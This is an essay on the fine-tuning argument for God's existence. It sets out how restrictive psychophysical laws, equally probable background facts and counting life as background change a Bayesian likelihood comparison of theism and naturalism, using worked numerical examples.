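# Equally Probable Background Facts and the Fine-Tuning Argument

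## The fine-tuning argument and the laws that link matter to mind

The fine-tuning argument is an argument for God's existence based on modern physics. The laws of physics contain numbers called physical constants, and physicists have calculated that most other values of these constants would have produced a universe without stars, chemistry or living things. Defenders of the argument hold that constants suited to life are very surprising if nature is all there is, but much less surprising if God made the universe. They conclude that the constants are evidence for God.

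Life matters to this argument mainly because living things have minds. Sinhababu (2016), in *Divine Fine-Tuning vs. Electrons in Love*, points out that a perfectly good God would care about minds "complex enough to support moral value", and would not particularly care whether the beings that have them are made of carbon. So the argument depends on physics and also on the laws that determine which arrangements of matter have minds, which philosophers call the psychophysical laws. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Are the Psychophysical Laws Fine-Tuned?*, defines them as laws about which kinds of physical system can have which kinds of mental state.

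### Two constants

The equations of a physical theory contain some numbers that physicists have to measure because nobody can derive them from the equations. In *Cosmological fine-tuning*, Lewis, Barnes and Goff (2025) count thirty-one of these in the current standard theories, twenty-five from particle physics and six from cosmology. The count includes a few facts about the initial state of the universe. Since the equations don't determine these numbers, physicists can ask what the same equations would predict with different ones. They ask this about any model to find out how sensitive its predictions are to its inputs.

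One of the thirty-one gives the strength of the strong nuclear force, which holds protons and neutrons together in the nucleus even though the protons repel one another electrically. When a star begins to burn hydrogen, an early product is the deuteron, a single proton joined to a single neutron. The deuteron is fragile. A typical nucleus has about ten times as much binding energy per particle, according to *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025). If the strong force were a few percent weaker, the deuteron would not hold together, according to the cosmologist Luke Barnes's *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (2021). Stars would then have to begin with collisions of three particles at once, which take such heat and density that anything big enough to burn would be too big to be stable. A still weaker force would leave carbon unstable, and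 eventually every element except hydrogen. If the force were more than about 50 percent stronger, almost all the hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* entry.

How exact the tuning is depends on what the universe is required to contain. According to the review *Fundamental constants* (2024), the window for the strong force shrinks to about 0.5 percent if the universe must contain plenty of both carbon and oxygen, and outside it stars make 30 to 1000 times less of one element or the other. Newer simulations have loosened the limit. Stars make carbon through one particular excited state of its nucleus, and *Fine-tunings in nucleosynthesis and the emergence of life* (Meißner, Metsch and Meyer, 2025) describes results in which the energy of that state can shift further than earlier studies allowed before carbon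 or oxygen runs short. The physicist Fred Adams, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks the habitable range of the constants is quite considerable.

The cosmological constant represents the energy of empty space, and a positive value accelerates the universe's expansion. Lewis and colleagues write that if it were ten thousand times larger, expansion would have pulled matter apart before any structure could form. Only a thin gas would exist, in which, as Barnes puts it, "the occasional particle collision is all that ever happens". A large negative value would have made the universe collapse again almost at once.

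The constants have a narrow life-permitting range compared with the values that theory leaves open, even if that range is wide compared with their actual values. The cosmological constant is an example. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser, 2024) models universes in which the constant runs from zero to 100,000 times its observed value. The share of ordinary matter that ever turns into stars peaks at about 27 percent, for values between a hundredth of ours and ours, and drops below 5 percent only when the constant is more than 100 times ours. But the natural estimate from quantum theory is too large by a factor of about 10<sup>120</sup>. On a scale that extends that far, even a range reaching a million times the observed value is tiny.

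The strong force is the favourite example of fine-tuning, but by that measure it is a rather weak one. Barnes leaves it out of his calculation in *A Reasonable Little Question* because its life-permitting values are not a particularly small part of the range one might have expected. Most of the improbability he calculates comes from the cosmological constant.

Dark energy may not be constant. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports signs that the energy behind the accelerating expansion changes over time. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a survey of millions of galaxies whose results are also hard to reconcile with current theory. The question is still open, but a changing dark energy would probably not solve the puzzle, since Barnes argues that the alternatives to a true constant usually add a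 new field and leave the problem of the vacuum's energy unsolved.

### Three claims under one name

People who say that the universe is "fine-tuned for life" may mean any of several things, and often mean all of them at once. Sinhababu's first premise is roughly that for intelligent life to exist, as it does, the constants must lie within very narrow ranges. The phrase "as it does" implies that our constants allow intelligent life, and the rest of the premise is that few others would. Sinhababu adds that the premise is true only on an assumption about what it takes to have a mind. It helps to give each of these claims its own letter.

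- S, for stringency: the range of constants that allows complex living bodies is a tiny part of the values the constants might have had.
- C, for life-permitting constants: the actual constants lie within that range.
- R, for restrictive psychophysical laws: only complex structures, such as brains, have minds.

In a rough parallel, very few combinations open a safe (S), the dial is set to one that does (C), and there is no money anywhere except inside the safe (R). Each of these could be true or false regardless of the others. If our equations had the wrong constants, S would still be true but C would be false, and if S is true, most universes with our equations are like that. C would be true without S in a universe whose laws were so lenient that nearly any constants would do. We can at least describe a universe with exactly our physics in which R is false because single electrons are conscious.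 Psychophysical laws that allow simple matter to have a rich mind are called permissive.

The difference between S and C also affects what one takes as the evidence. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, notes that some authors treat the tuning as background and the fact that the constants permit life as the evidence, while most treat the tuning itself as the evidence, since that is what scientists discovered and found surprising. People already knew that the universe permits life when physicists began to notice, in the 1970s, that it does so only for a small range of constants.

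Physics supports S fairly well. The usual worry is that we know only one kind of life and may be unable to imagine others. Lewis and colleagues reply that their limits do not depend on carbon or on any definition of life, because they distinguish between "universes that can stick things together and universes that cannot". A universe whose only chemical compound is molecular hydrogen could not support any sort of organism. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) argues that the form of our laws must be special as well, because by its calculations a typical set of laws with so many conditions to meet and so few adjustable constants would have no life-permitting setting. These arguments do not explain why the constants have the values they do, and physicists disagree about that. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), 26.0 percent of respondents called the values brute facts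 that need no further explanation, 19.9 percent favoured selection among many universes, and 8.9 percent chose an intelligent designer.

What physics supports, though, is a conclusion about matter. Consider a universe where the strong force has less than a quarter of its actual strength, so that hydrogen is the only element. A physicist can work out that the atoms there will pair up into molecules and do little else. No calculation will show that the hydrogen feels nothing, because the standard theories contain no quantity for feeling. To reach the absence of minds one has to go through these steps:

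1. With those constants there is no complex chemistry. (Physics.)
2. Without complex chemistry there are no brains, nor anything of similar complexity.
3. Only structures of that complexity have minds. (R.)
4. So there are no minds.

The third step seems so obvious that it is easy to overlook. Robin Collins, a philosopher who defends the fine-tuning argument, says in a passage quoted by Cavedon-Taylor that "there is simply not enough stable complexity" in hydrogen gas for an intelligent being. Given R, he is right. In *Prior Probabilities in the Argument from Fine-Tuning*, Swinburne, another defender, lists what a body like ours must contain: a processor that turns the states of the sense organs into brain states that give rise to beliefs, a memory bank, and further brain states that give rise to desires. These are things that R requires, and the list is sensible for creatures whose mental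 life depends on their brains in the way that ours seems to.

We believe R because everything we confidently credit with a mind has a brain, and simple matter shows no sign of thinking. Panpsychists, who hold that even elementary particles have some form of mind, would dispute this. Sinhababu assumes that they are wrong, and adds that if protons and electrons did have loves and friendships, the fine-tuning argument would fail immediately, since minds would not need fine-tuned constants even in our universe.

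### Theism, naturalism and likelihood

The argument compares two hypotheses. Theism (T) is the hypothesis that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God made the universe. Naturalism (N) is the hypothesis that the natural world is all there is. Other hypotheses are possible, and Lewis and colleagues also consider a God of limited power. But a fact can favour T over N even if a third hypothesis does better than both.

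A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty and 0.5 means thinking a claim as likely as not. A conditional probability, written P(A|B), is the probability of A supposing that B is true. When B is a hypothesis and A is a fact that might count as evidence, P(A|B) is called the likelihood of A on B. So P(C|N) is how strongly one should expect life-permitting constants if naturalism is true. The most common mistake in this area is to confuse this with P(N|C), the probability of naturalism given life-permitting constants.

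Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame give a good example. A jar contains either ten or a thousand ping-pong balls, numbered from 1 upwards, and each hypothesis starts with a credence of 0.5. Someone draws ball number 3. The likelihood of that draw is 0.1 if there are ten balls and 0.001 if there are a thousand. Because the draw is a hundred times more likely on the first hypothesis, the odds in its favor move from even to a hundred to one, and the credence in ten balls rises to about 0.99.

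### Barnes's argument and its background

Barnes's *A Reasonable Little Question* gives one of the most careful versions of the fine-tuning argument. This version has four steps, stated here using the letters above.

1. Take some background information B. If a piece of evidence is much more probable on one theory together with B than on another theory together with B, it strongly favours the first theory over the second.
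2. P(C|N,B) is vanishingly small.
3. P(C|T,B) is not vanishingly small.
4. So C strongly favours theism over naturalism.

The conclusion is comparative, so it does not establish how probable God's existence is, because that also depends on its prior probability.

The second step would ideally consider every possible set of physical laws, but nobody can do that, so Barnes keeps the equations of the standard theories fixed and varies only the constants. Naturalism gives no reason to expect one value over another, so we should spread our credence over the whole range. By S, only a tiny fraction of that credence falls on values that permit life (less than one part in 10<sup>136</sup>, on Barnes's estimate). For the third step, Barnes argues that God would have some reason for making a universe, that living creatures are a plausible one, and that the number of candidate reasons cannot be anything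 like 10<sup>136</sup>.

What we include in the background information B can decide the result of the comparison. B has to be the same for both theories, since otherwise we would be testing them against different information. In the jar example, suppose we learn beforehand that the ball will be drawn at random from balls 1 to 4 only. The likelihood of number 3 is then 0.25 on either hypothesis, so the draw gives us no evidence about which jar it is. This can happen even if the rule itself was equally probable on both hypotheses.

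Barnes (2021) uses B only for information that does not reveal which possible world is actual, such as mathematics and the consequences that theorists derive from a given set of equations. He supplies the fact that our universe obeys the standard theories separately, as something to take as given on both theism and naturalism.

None of the four steps mentions psychophysical laws. The second step doesn't need them, because it concerns only how much of the range of constants allows complex bodies. The third step relies on them. If God wants creatures with minds, and minds require complex bodies, then God has a reason to choose constants that allow such bodies. Without R, that reason is weaker, since God might have given minds to any kind of matter. A defender of the argument will want to hold R fixed under both naturalism and theism, as Barnes does with the equations of physics, and will say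 that this is fair because naturalists and theists have equally little reason to expect restrictive laws.

Suppose that is right, and P(R|T) equals P(R|N). Can we then add R to the background and compare P(C|T,R,B) with P(C|N,R,B)? If so, do those two probabilities determine how far the constants favour theism, or does the answer depend on something else that was added to the background along with R?

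## How an equally probable fact enters a Bayesian update

If the restrictive laws are equally probable under theism and naturalism, adding them to the background does not change the odds between the two hypotheses. But the laws may still affect how strongly the constants count for theism, and in the fine-tuning argument they affect it a great deal. Both points follow from a short piece of algebra.

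### The three-factor rule

The conditional probability P(A|B) is the probability that A and B are both true, divided by the probability that B is true. *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, the Notre Dame lecture, explains this as the proportion of all the ways B could be true in which A is also true. Multiplying both sides of this definition by P(B) gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B).

Suppose we learn both R and C and want the new odds between theism and naturalism.

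1. By the definition, P(T|R,C) = P(T and R and C) / P(R and C).
2. The top of that fraction equals P(T) × P(R|T) × P(C|T,R). Theism has to be true, R has to be true given theism, and C has to be true given theism and R.
3. The same steps for naturalism give P(N|R,C) = P(N) × P(R|N) × P(C|N,R) / P(R and C).
4. When we divide the result for theism by the result for naturalism, P(R and C) cancels, because it is the same number in both.

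That leaves the three-factor rule:

P(T|R,C) / P(N|R,C) = [P(T) / P(N)] × [P(R|T) / P(R|N)] × [P(C|T,R) / P(C|N,R)]

The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of R and by the likelihood ratio of C given R. Every probability in the formula is also conditional on the background information B, which is omitted only to save space.

The rule is standard wherever people put numbers on evidence. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), in *The Bayes' factor*, recommend it for criminal trials, where the prosecution and the defence supply the rival hypotheses. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, recalls that Alan Turing used the likelihood ratio for codebreaking in 1941 and called it the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis. Good told Turing that this was essentially an application of Bayes's theorem.

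The premise that P(R|T) equals P(R|N) affects the calculation only by setting the middle factor to 1, so learning R by itself does not change the odds.

A theist gains nothing by building R into the hypothesis instead of relying on the equality premise. Let T+ be the hypothesis that God exists and chose restrictive laws. T+ makes R certain, but its prior probability is P(T) × P(R|T), so whatever the theory gains in likelihood it loses in its prior. Barnes (2017) explains why this sort of move fails in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, and advises, "don't smuggle data into your theory". Similarly, a naturalist who builds R into naturalism has a prior of P(N) × P(R|N). If the equality premise is true, P(R|T) and P(R|N) are equal, so both priors shrink by the same factor, which cancels when the two hypotheses are compared.

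### A worked example

Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.1 in theism and 0.9 in naturalism, which makes the odds 1 to 9. R has a likelihood of 1/2 on each hypothesis. Given R, life-permitting constants are certain on theism and have a probability of 1/1000 on naturalism. (These numbers are for easy arithmetic. The figure Barnes defends for naturalism is far smaller than 1/1000, and hardly anyone would call the constants certain on theism.)

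After R, the odds of theism to naturalism are 1/9 × (1/2)/(1/2), which is still 1/9. After C, they are 1/9 × 1/(1/1000), or 1000 to 9. If theism and naturalism are the only candidates, the credence in theism is 1000/1009, about 99.1 percent.

We can picture credence as 20,000 equally probable worlds, with theism true in 2,000 and naturalism in 18,000. Learning R removes half of each group, leaving 1,000 theistic worlds and 9,000 naturalistic ones. Learning C then removes all but 9 of the naturalistic worlds and none of the theistic ones.

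The value 1/2 does not affect the result. If R were a one-in-a-million fact on both hypotheses, the picture would have to start with many more worlds, but the odds would still go from 1:9 to 1000:9. A defender of the fine-tuning argument therefore does not have to explain why the psychophysical laws are restrictive, or even say how surprising that is, but does need R to be equally probable on both hypotheses. If R were a thousand times less probable on theism than on naturalism, the middle factor would be 1/1000, which would cancel the effect of the constants and leave the odds at 1:9.

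### Credences can move when the odds do not

The figure of 99.1 percent depends on there being no third hypothesis, because equal likelihoods preserve the ratio between two credences but not the credences themselves.

Suppose theism and naturalism each have a credence of 0.3, and a third hypothesis, perhaps one on which we would expect even simple matter to have a mind, has the remaining 0.4. R has a likelihood of 0.5 on both theism and naturalism, and 0.1 on the third hypothesis. Multiplying each credence by its likelihood gives 0.15, 0.15 and 0.04, which add up to 0.34. Dividing each product by that total raises theism and naturalism to about 0.44 each and lowers the third hypothesis to about 0.12.

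So R is neutral between theism and naturalism here, but it is still evidence for each, since it raises the probability of both by nearly half. If the likelihoods were reversed (0.1, 0.1 and 0.5), both probabilities would drop to about 0.12. Taroni and colleagues use "neutral" more strictly, for a fact that leaves the credence in a hypothesis unchanged. The two uses agree if the two hypotheses cover every possibility. If they don't, the equality premise is not enough to support the claim that the restrictive laws "make no difference to whether God exists".

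Two hypotheses can give a fact different probabilities even if neither refers to it, though this is easy to overlook. Imagine an unsigned note in green ink that either Anna or Ben wrote. Neither "Anna wrote it" nor "Ben wrote it" refers to ink, but if Ben nearly always writes in green and Anna never does, the ink is strong evidence that Ben wrote the note. We get the likelihoods from everything we know about Anna and Ben, not only from the wording of the hypotheses.

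Naturalism gives us very little information about which laws to expect. *Testing the Multiverse* (2017) therefore calls it "non-informative", and compares it to the hypothesis that a burglar guessed a 12-digit security code. That hypothesis favours no code over any other, so it gives each one a probability of one in a trillion. We can't infer from this how probable the correct code is on a rival hypothesis. If the burglar had seen the code written down, for example, the correct code would be close to certain.

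When neither hypothesis gives us any reason to expect the fact or its opposite, many people turn to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to the alternatives. Ballivian (2017), in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidentially Irrelevant?*, lays out an argument of this kind. A life-permitting universe may be barely or widely life-permitting, and we have no reason to expect one over the other from either God or chance, so we should assign each a probability of one half on both hypotheses.

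The principle needs a list of alternatives, and different lists give different probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about a designer's tastes could treat every life-permitting world as equally likely, or every degree of stringency. *Fine-Tuning Divine Indifference* (Dorst and Dorst 2020) estimates that these two ways of being indifferent give probabilities for laws as stringent as ours that differ by more than fifty orders of magnitude. Someone who used one list for theism and the other for naturalism would get vastly unequal likelihoods despite having no opinion about either case. So the equality premise needs a positive argument, not just the claim that nobody knows what to expect.

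### Two coins

Suppose the equality premise is true, so the fact has a likelihood ratio of 1. The fact is then no evidence on its own, but leaving it out can still change the result of the update, as a simple case shows.

Someone tosses two fair coins where we can't see them. One hypothesis is that they match (heads-heads or tails-tails), the other that they differ (heads-tails or tails-heads), and the odds are even. We learn that the first coin landed heads. That is true of one of the two matching outcomes and one of the two differing outcomes, so its likelihood is 1/2 on both hypotheses and the odds stay even. Learning only that the second coin landed heads would also leave the odds even. But if we learn both facts, we know that the coins match.

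The three-factor rule handles this case correctly because its last factor is conditional. Given that the first coin landed heads, the second must be heads if the coins match and tails if they differ. Multiplying the coins' separate likelihood ratios, 1 by 1, would wrongly imply that two heads are no evidence about whether the coins match.

A court could make this mistake. Under the American rule on relevant evidence, which Taroni and colleagues quote, an item is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. A judge who applied that test to each coin separately would exclude both, even though together they are a proof.

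Much real evidence works partly in this way, though rarely so neatly. *Focused Correlation, Confirmation, and the Jigsaw Puzzle of Variable Evidence* (Schlosshauer and Wheeler 2011) describes auditors who find an irregularity in a company's books and send out three teams. One team learns that Carson, a bookkeeper, is getting divorced, another that he has a Brazilian lover, and the third that he flew to Rio de Janeiro next to a dodgy financier. Each discovery on its own suggests little more than a midlife crisis, but together they suggest fraud, so the auditors want to question him.

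*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in law, has a similar case with witnesses. The first witness tells a story that would clear the defendant, but it is so odd that she may have made it up. A second, independent witness then tells the same story. Two liars who hadn't spoken to each other would be very unlikely to invent the same odd story, so the oddness that counted against the first witness now makes the pair convincing.

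Two pieces of evidence can even point one way separately and the opposite way together. Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance*, borrows an example from Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who worked on the logic of probability. Ten people, five men and five women, play in a chess tournament, and each is equally likely to win. They divide up like this:

| | Local players | Players from out of town |
|---|---|---|
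| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Three of the five local players are men, and so are three of the five juniors. Learning only that a local player won, or only that a junior won, therefore raises the probability of a male winner from 1/2 to 3/5. But only one of the three local juniors is a man, so if we learn both facts, the probability falls to 1/3.

The odds of a male winner start at 1 to 1. The probability that the winner is local is 3/5 if a man won and 2/5 if a woman did, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The ratio for a junior winner is also 1.5 when we know nothing else. But among the local players, one of the three men and both women are juniors, so once we know the winner is local, the ratio for a junior is 1/3. Multiplying 1.5 by 1/3 gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 1/3, as in the table.

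An equally probable fact can also destroy evidence. In the ping-pong example, the rule that only balls 1 to 4 could come out destroyed evidence in this way. So if someone shows only that R is neutral, we don't yet know whether R strengthens the constants as evidence, weakens them or leaves their strength as evidence unchanged.

### When a neutral fact drops out

A neutral fact R drops out of the calculation when it leaves the likelihood ratio of C unchanged:

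P(C|T,R) / P(C|N,R) = P(C|T) / P(C|N)

This happens most simply when R has nothing to do with the case. Taroni and colleagues consider evidence together with an irrelevant item, such as the toss of a coin in another building. If the coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, adding "and the coin landed heads" to the evidence halves its likelihood on both hypotheses, so the ratio stays the same. They use this to argue that we should measure the strength of evidence by a ratio. If we measured it by the difference between the likelihoods, evidence with likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.1 would have a strength of 0.3, and adding the coin toss would reduce that to 0.15, although an irrelevant fact shouldn't change the strength of the evidence.

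R also drops out when it changes the probability of C by the same factor on both hypotheses. Suppose a street camera would photograph a suspect's car with probability 0.4 if he is guilty and 0.1 if he is innocent. We then learn that the camera was off for more of the night than we had thought, and the two probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.05. A photograph is now half as likely on either hypothesis, but it would still favour guilt by a factor of 4.

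The equality premise lets us replace R's own likelihood ratio with 1, but it does not justify deleting R from the likelihoods of C, because that requires C's likelihood ratio to be the same with R as without it.

The restrictive laws almost certainly don't meet that condition. On naturalism, R should make no difference to C, since nothing adjusts the constants to suit the laws about minds. On theism, R might make C much more likely, because it gives God a reason to choose constants that allow complex bodies.

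### Narrower ranges

Stringency (S), the narrowness of the life-permitting range, can also matter even when it is neutral. Darren Bradley's *Weisberg on design* (2012) gives the clearest treatment. It replies to the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, who had argued that a designer would be no more likely than blind chance to produce a universe with stringent laws. Bradley grants this for the sake of argument, which makes S neutral, and then asks how strongly the other fact, that our constants permit life, supports a designer.

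Let x be the fraction of possible settings that permit life. If there is no designer, and the constants come from something like a random process, the probability of life-permitting constants is x. If there is a designer who is sure to create life, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/x.

- If every setting permits life, x is 1 and the ratio is 1. Life is no evidence for a designer at all.
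- If half of them do, the ratio is 2.
- If one in a thousand does, the ratio is 1000.

The narrower the range, the more strongly life supports design, even though the narrowness itself favours neither hypothesis. Bradley states the result as the difference between the two likelihoods, but their ratio shows the effect more clearly. When x shrinks from a tenth to a thousandth, the difference grows only from 0.9 to 0.999, but the ratio grows from 10 to 1000.

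As Bradley points out, life supports design as long as it is more probable with a designer than without one, so the designer doesn't have to be certain to create life. If the designer would create life with probability d, and life would arise by chance with probability x, the ratio is d/x. With d at 1/100 and x at 1/1000, the ratio is 10. With the same d but x at 1/50, the ratio is 1/2, and life is less probable with the designer than by chance. The rule that a narrower range gives stronger evidence also assumes that d stays fixed as x shrinks. That is reasonable for an all-powerful designer, who can hit a small target as easily as a large one, but doubtful for a designer with less precise control.

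Physicists use the same arithmetic on ordinary theories. Barnes imagines two theories about a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. One leaves the value open, and the other requires exactly 0.5. A rough experiment finds a value of 0.45, give or take 0.2. The open theory gives a result in that range a probability of 0.4, and the strict theory gives it a probability of 1, so the result favours the strict theory by a factor of only 2.5. A better experiment finds 0.50002, give or take 0.00005. The open theory gives a result in this narrower range a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the strict theory still gives it a probability of 1, so the result favours the strict theory by a factor of 10,000.

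In this example the range is narrow because somebody built a better instrument. Barnes argues that the probability of life-permitting constants, by contrast, doesn't depend on how precisely anyone measures them. The range that permits life could have turned out to cover most of the possible values. This is his reply to the suspicion that the small probability in the fine-tuning argument also results from how precisely we describe our universe, since any universe looks improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Bradley doesn't think we can conclude from the argument that God exists. He agrees that the constants need explaining but prefers to explain them by many universes.

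### The order of the evidence

The three-factor rule takes R first and C second. We could instead factor the same joint probability as P(C|T) × P(R|T,C), and likewise for naturalism, so that C's own likelihood ratio comes first and the ratio of R given C comes second. The two versions must agree because they use the same joint probabilities. Barnes treats it as a basic requirement on reasoning with probabilities that every route to a conclusion must lead to the same answer. He adds that the division into evidence and background is "purely for convenience". Good recommends that jurors imagine the evidence had arrived in some other order and check whether their judgments still fit together.

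The total does not depend on the order, but the share of it that each fact seems to contribute does. To see how much, change the main example so that restrictive laws are very improbable on both hypotheses, at 1/1000 each. Given R, life-permitting constants are still certain on theism and have a probability of 1/1000 on naturalism. Let them also have a probability of 1/1000 on theism when the laws are permissive, because a God who can give minds to hydrogen has no use for special constants. The prior odds are 1 to 9 as before. Spread over ten million equally probable worlds, the credences look like this:

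| Worlds in which | Theism is true | Naturalism is true | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything may hold | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 1 to 9 |
| the laws are restrictive (R) | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1 to 9 |
| the constants permit life (C) | 1,999 | 9,000 | about 2 to 9 |
| both R and C hold | 1,000 | 9 | 1000 to 9 |

If someone learns R first, the odds of theism stay at 1 to 9, and learning C then multiplies them by 1000. If someone learns C first, the odds roughly double, which raises the credence in theism to about 18 percent, and learning R then multiplies the odds by about 500. For the second person, the constants are weak evidence and the restrictive laws, supposedly neutral, are strong evidence. Both people finish with a credence of 99.1 percent.

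Whether a fact is neutral between theism and naturalism always depends on the background. R can be neutral at the start and strongly favor theism after C, because C removes the worlds without life-permitting constants. Of the theistic worlds that remain, about half (1,000 out of 1,999) have restrictive laws, since those are the worlds where God had a reason to choose life-permitting constants. Of the naturalistic worlds that remain, only 9 out of 9,000 have restrictive laws.

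The reply that God had no need of these constants is very nearly true in the example. In 99.9 percent of the theistic worlds the laws are permissive, and life-permitting constants are exactly as improbable in those worlds as they are on naturalism. Taken alone, the constants favour theism by a factor of only 2. But we also have good reason to think that our laws are restrictive (R), and the two facts together favour theism by a factor of 1000. A critic who works out the factor of 2 and then sets the laws aside as equally probable on both sides repeats the mistake about the coins, because once the constants are taken into account, R is 500 times as probable on theism as on naturalism.

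If R has probability 1/2, as in the original example, and the same rule applies for permissive laws, the proportions are reversed. C alone has a ratio of about 500, and R given C about 2. The probability of the restrictive laws affects how the evidence divides between the two facts, but not the total, as long as that probability is the same on both hypotheses.

One version of the reply does consider the two facts together. In *Fine-Tuning is Everybody's Problem (Part One)*, the blogger bothsidesbrigade argues that naturalists have trouble explaining why we exist at all, that theists have trouble explaining why we exist as biological creatures, and that the two facts together are equally improbable on either view. The post compares our situation to that of a guest with amnesia who wakes up in a hotel with trillions of rooms, in the only one with a broken lock. A manager who picks a room at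 random is no more likely to choose this one than a guest who tries a single door at random.

But if the equality premise is true, the package isn't equally improbable on theism and naturalism. In the example, its probability is one in a thousand on theism and one in a million on naturalism. For these to be equal, R would have to be a thousand times more probable on naturalism than on theism. The blogger's reasoning depends on something like this, because the blogger assumes that if naturalism is true and we exist, we are almost certainly biological. That holds only if permissive laws are very improbable on naturalism. Otherwise, most minds in naturalistic worlds would belong to particles and clouds of gas.

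The hotel example has no counterpart to the restrictive laws. To add one, suppose that every room but one is under water, and that this flood was equally likely whether a manager or the guest chose the room. A manager who wants the guest to survive will choose the dry room, while a guest who picks at random will almost certainly drown. The flood alone favours neither explanation, but once we know about it, finding the guest alive in the only dry room is very good evidence that a manager chose it.

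## What happens when the existence of life is counted as background

The guest in the flooded hotel might reason differently. He knows that he is alive, and a living guest has to be in the dry room, whether a manager put him there or he got there by luck. Once he takes his survival for granted, being in the dry room gives him no evidence about how he got there. Some critics of the fine-tuning argument reason this way about the universe. Since we have always known that life exists, they count its existence as background, and the life-permitting constants are then no longer evidence for God.

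Let L be the fact that the universe contains living things with complex bodies. Because L is about bodies, physics alone connects it to the constants. If L were about minds, the connection would also need R.

### Ikeda and Jefferys's argument

Michael Ikeda and Bill Jefferys turned this line of thought into a short theorem, which Nygaard (2019) examines closely in *Fine-Tuning and Probability*. They compare naturalism with any supernatural hypothesis, but the steps are the same for theism.

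1. If naturalism is true and there is life, the constants must permit life, since nothing else could have produced it. So P(C|N,L) = 1.
2. If theism is true and there is life, the constants might still be wrong for it, because an all-powerful God could keep creatures alive in a universe whose physics would otherwise kill them. So P(C|T,L) is at most 1.
3. The likelihood ratio of C, given life, is therefore at most 1.
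4. So for someone who already knows that life exists, learning C cannot raise the odds of theism, and it lowers them if there was any chance of life by miracle.

None of these steps depends on how narrow the life-permitting range is, so the result is the same whether one setting in two permits life or only one in 10<sup>136</sup>.

The theorem is correct, though it sounds like a trick. Nygaard explains it by sorting the possible universes that contain life. In some, nature produced life without help. In others, there is a supernatural being and the constants permit life. In the rest, the constants don't permit life, but a supernatural being sustains it anyway. Learning C eliminates only universes of this last sort, all of which contain a supernatural being. If physicists had instead found that our constants make life impossible, that finding and our existence would together have refuted naturalism.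 When one result of a test would refute a hypothesis, the other result must favour it at least slightly.

Nygaard nevertheless thinks the theorem is of little use against the fine-tuning argument, because learning that the constants permit life is different from learning that such constants are extremely improbable on naturalism. As the life-permitting range shrinks towards zero, life becomes nearly impossible on naturalism. Someone who knows both that life exists and that the range is that small should already be nearly certain that naturalism is false, even though learning C won't lower the probability of naturalism any further.

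### Where the evidence goes

In the main example, the odds of theism start at 1 to 9. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that life appears wherever the constants permit it. Then, given R, life is as probable as life-permitting constants if theism is true, and also if theism is false.

| Fact, in the order learned | Likelihood on theism | Likelihood on naturalism | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
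|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 to 9 |
| L, given R | 1 | 1/1000 | 1000 | 1000 to 9 |
| C, given R and L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1000 to 9 |

Ikeda and Jefferys are right about the last row, where the constants don't change the odds once we know that there is life. But the odds at that point are already 1000 to 9. A critic who assumes life and still starts from 1 to 9 has left out the row for L. Of the 9,000 naturalistic worlds with restrictive laws, 8,991 contain no life, and assuming life rules them out.

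The same is true if God sometimes works by miracle. Suppose that, given R, God is certain to create life but half the time chooses hostile constants and sustains the creatures anyway. Life still has a ratio of 1000. Given life, C has a ratio of 1/2, so C is evidence against theism, as the theorem implies. Together, the two facts still favour theism by a factor of 500, and the final credence in theism is about 98 percent.

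Barnes tells a story with this structure, which Nygaard retells and repairs. Your grandfather says that he is Magneto, a comic-book character who can move metal with his mind. You don't believe him. Then a nearby explosion sends several tons of sharp metal at the porch where you are both sitting, and the shards cover every inch of the house except for your two outlines. (Nygaard adds poison to the shards, so that a scratch would have killed you.) Given that you are alive, the shards must have missed you, whether they flew freely or somebody steered them. So once you have taken your survival into account, learning that they missed can't make free flight any less probable. Barnes concludes that something is wrong with the theorem. It seems better to say, as Nygaard does, that the theorem holds here too, but your survival had already made free flight extremely improbable.

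### The price of a background fact

With life included, the three-factor rule gains a fourth factor, P(L|T,R) / P(L|N,R), and the factor for the constants becomes P(C|T,R,L) / P(C|N,R,L).

We may move any fact we know into the background, as long as we multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio. For a neutral fact, such as R if the equality premise is true, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. A critic can also move the existence of life into the background, but has to multiply the odds by its ratio of 1000 first.

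How much evidence we lose by counting life as background also depends on which hypotheses we are comparing. Monton (2006), in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, compares theism with the hypothesis that there are many universes with different constants. With enough universes, some are bound to have constants that permit life, so the existence of a life-permitting universe is about as probable on that hypothesis as on theism. Someone comparing only those two hypotheses would therefore lose almost no evidence by treating life as background.

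### The firing squad

The philosopher Elliott Sober made the stronger claim that we must include our own existence, because we should reason from everything we know. Since we could not have observed constants that rule us out, he argued, the probability that the constants allow life is 1 on either hypothesis, and the fine-tuning argument fails.

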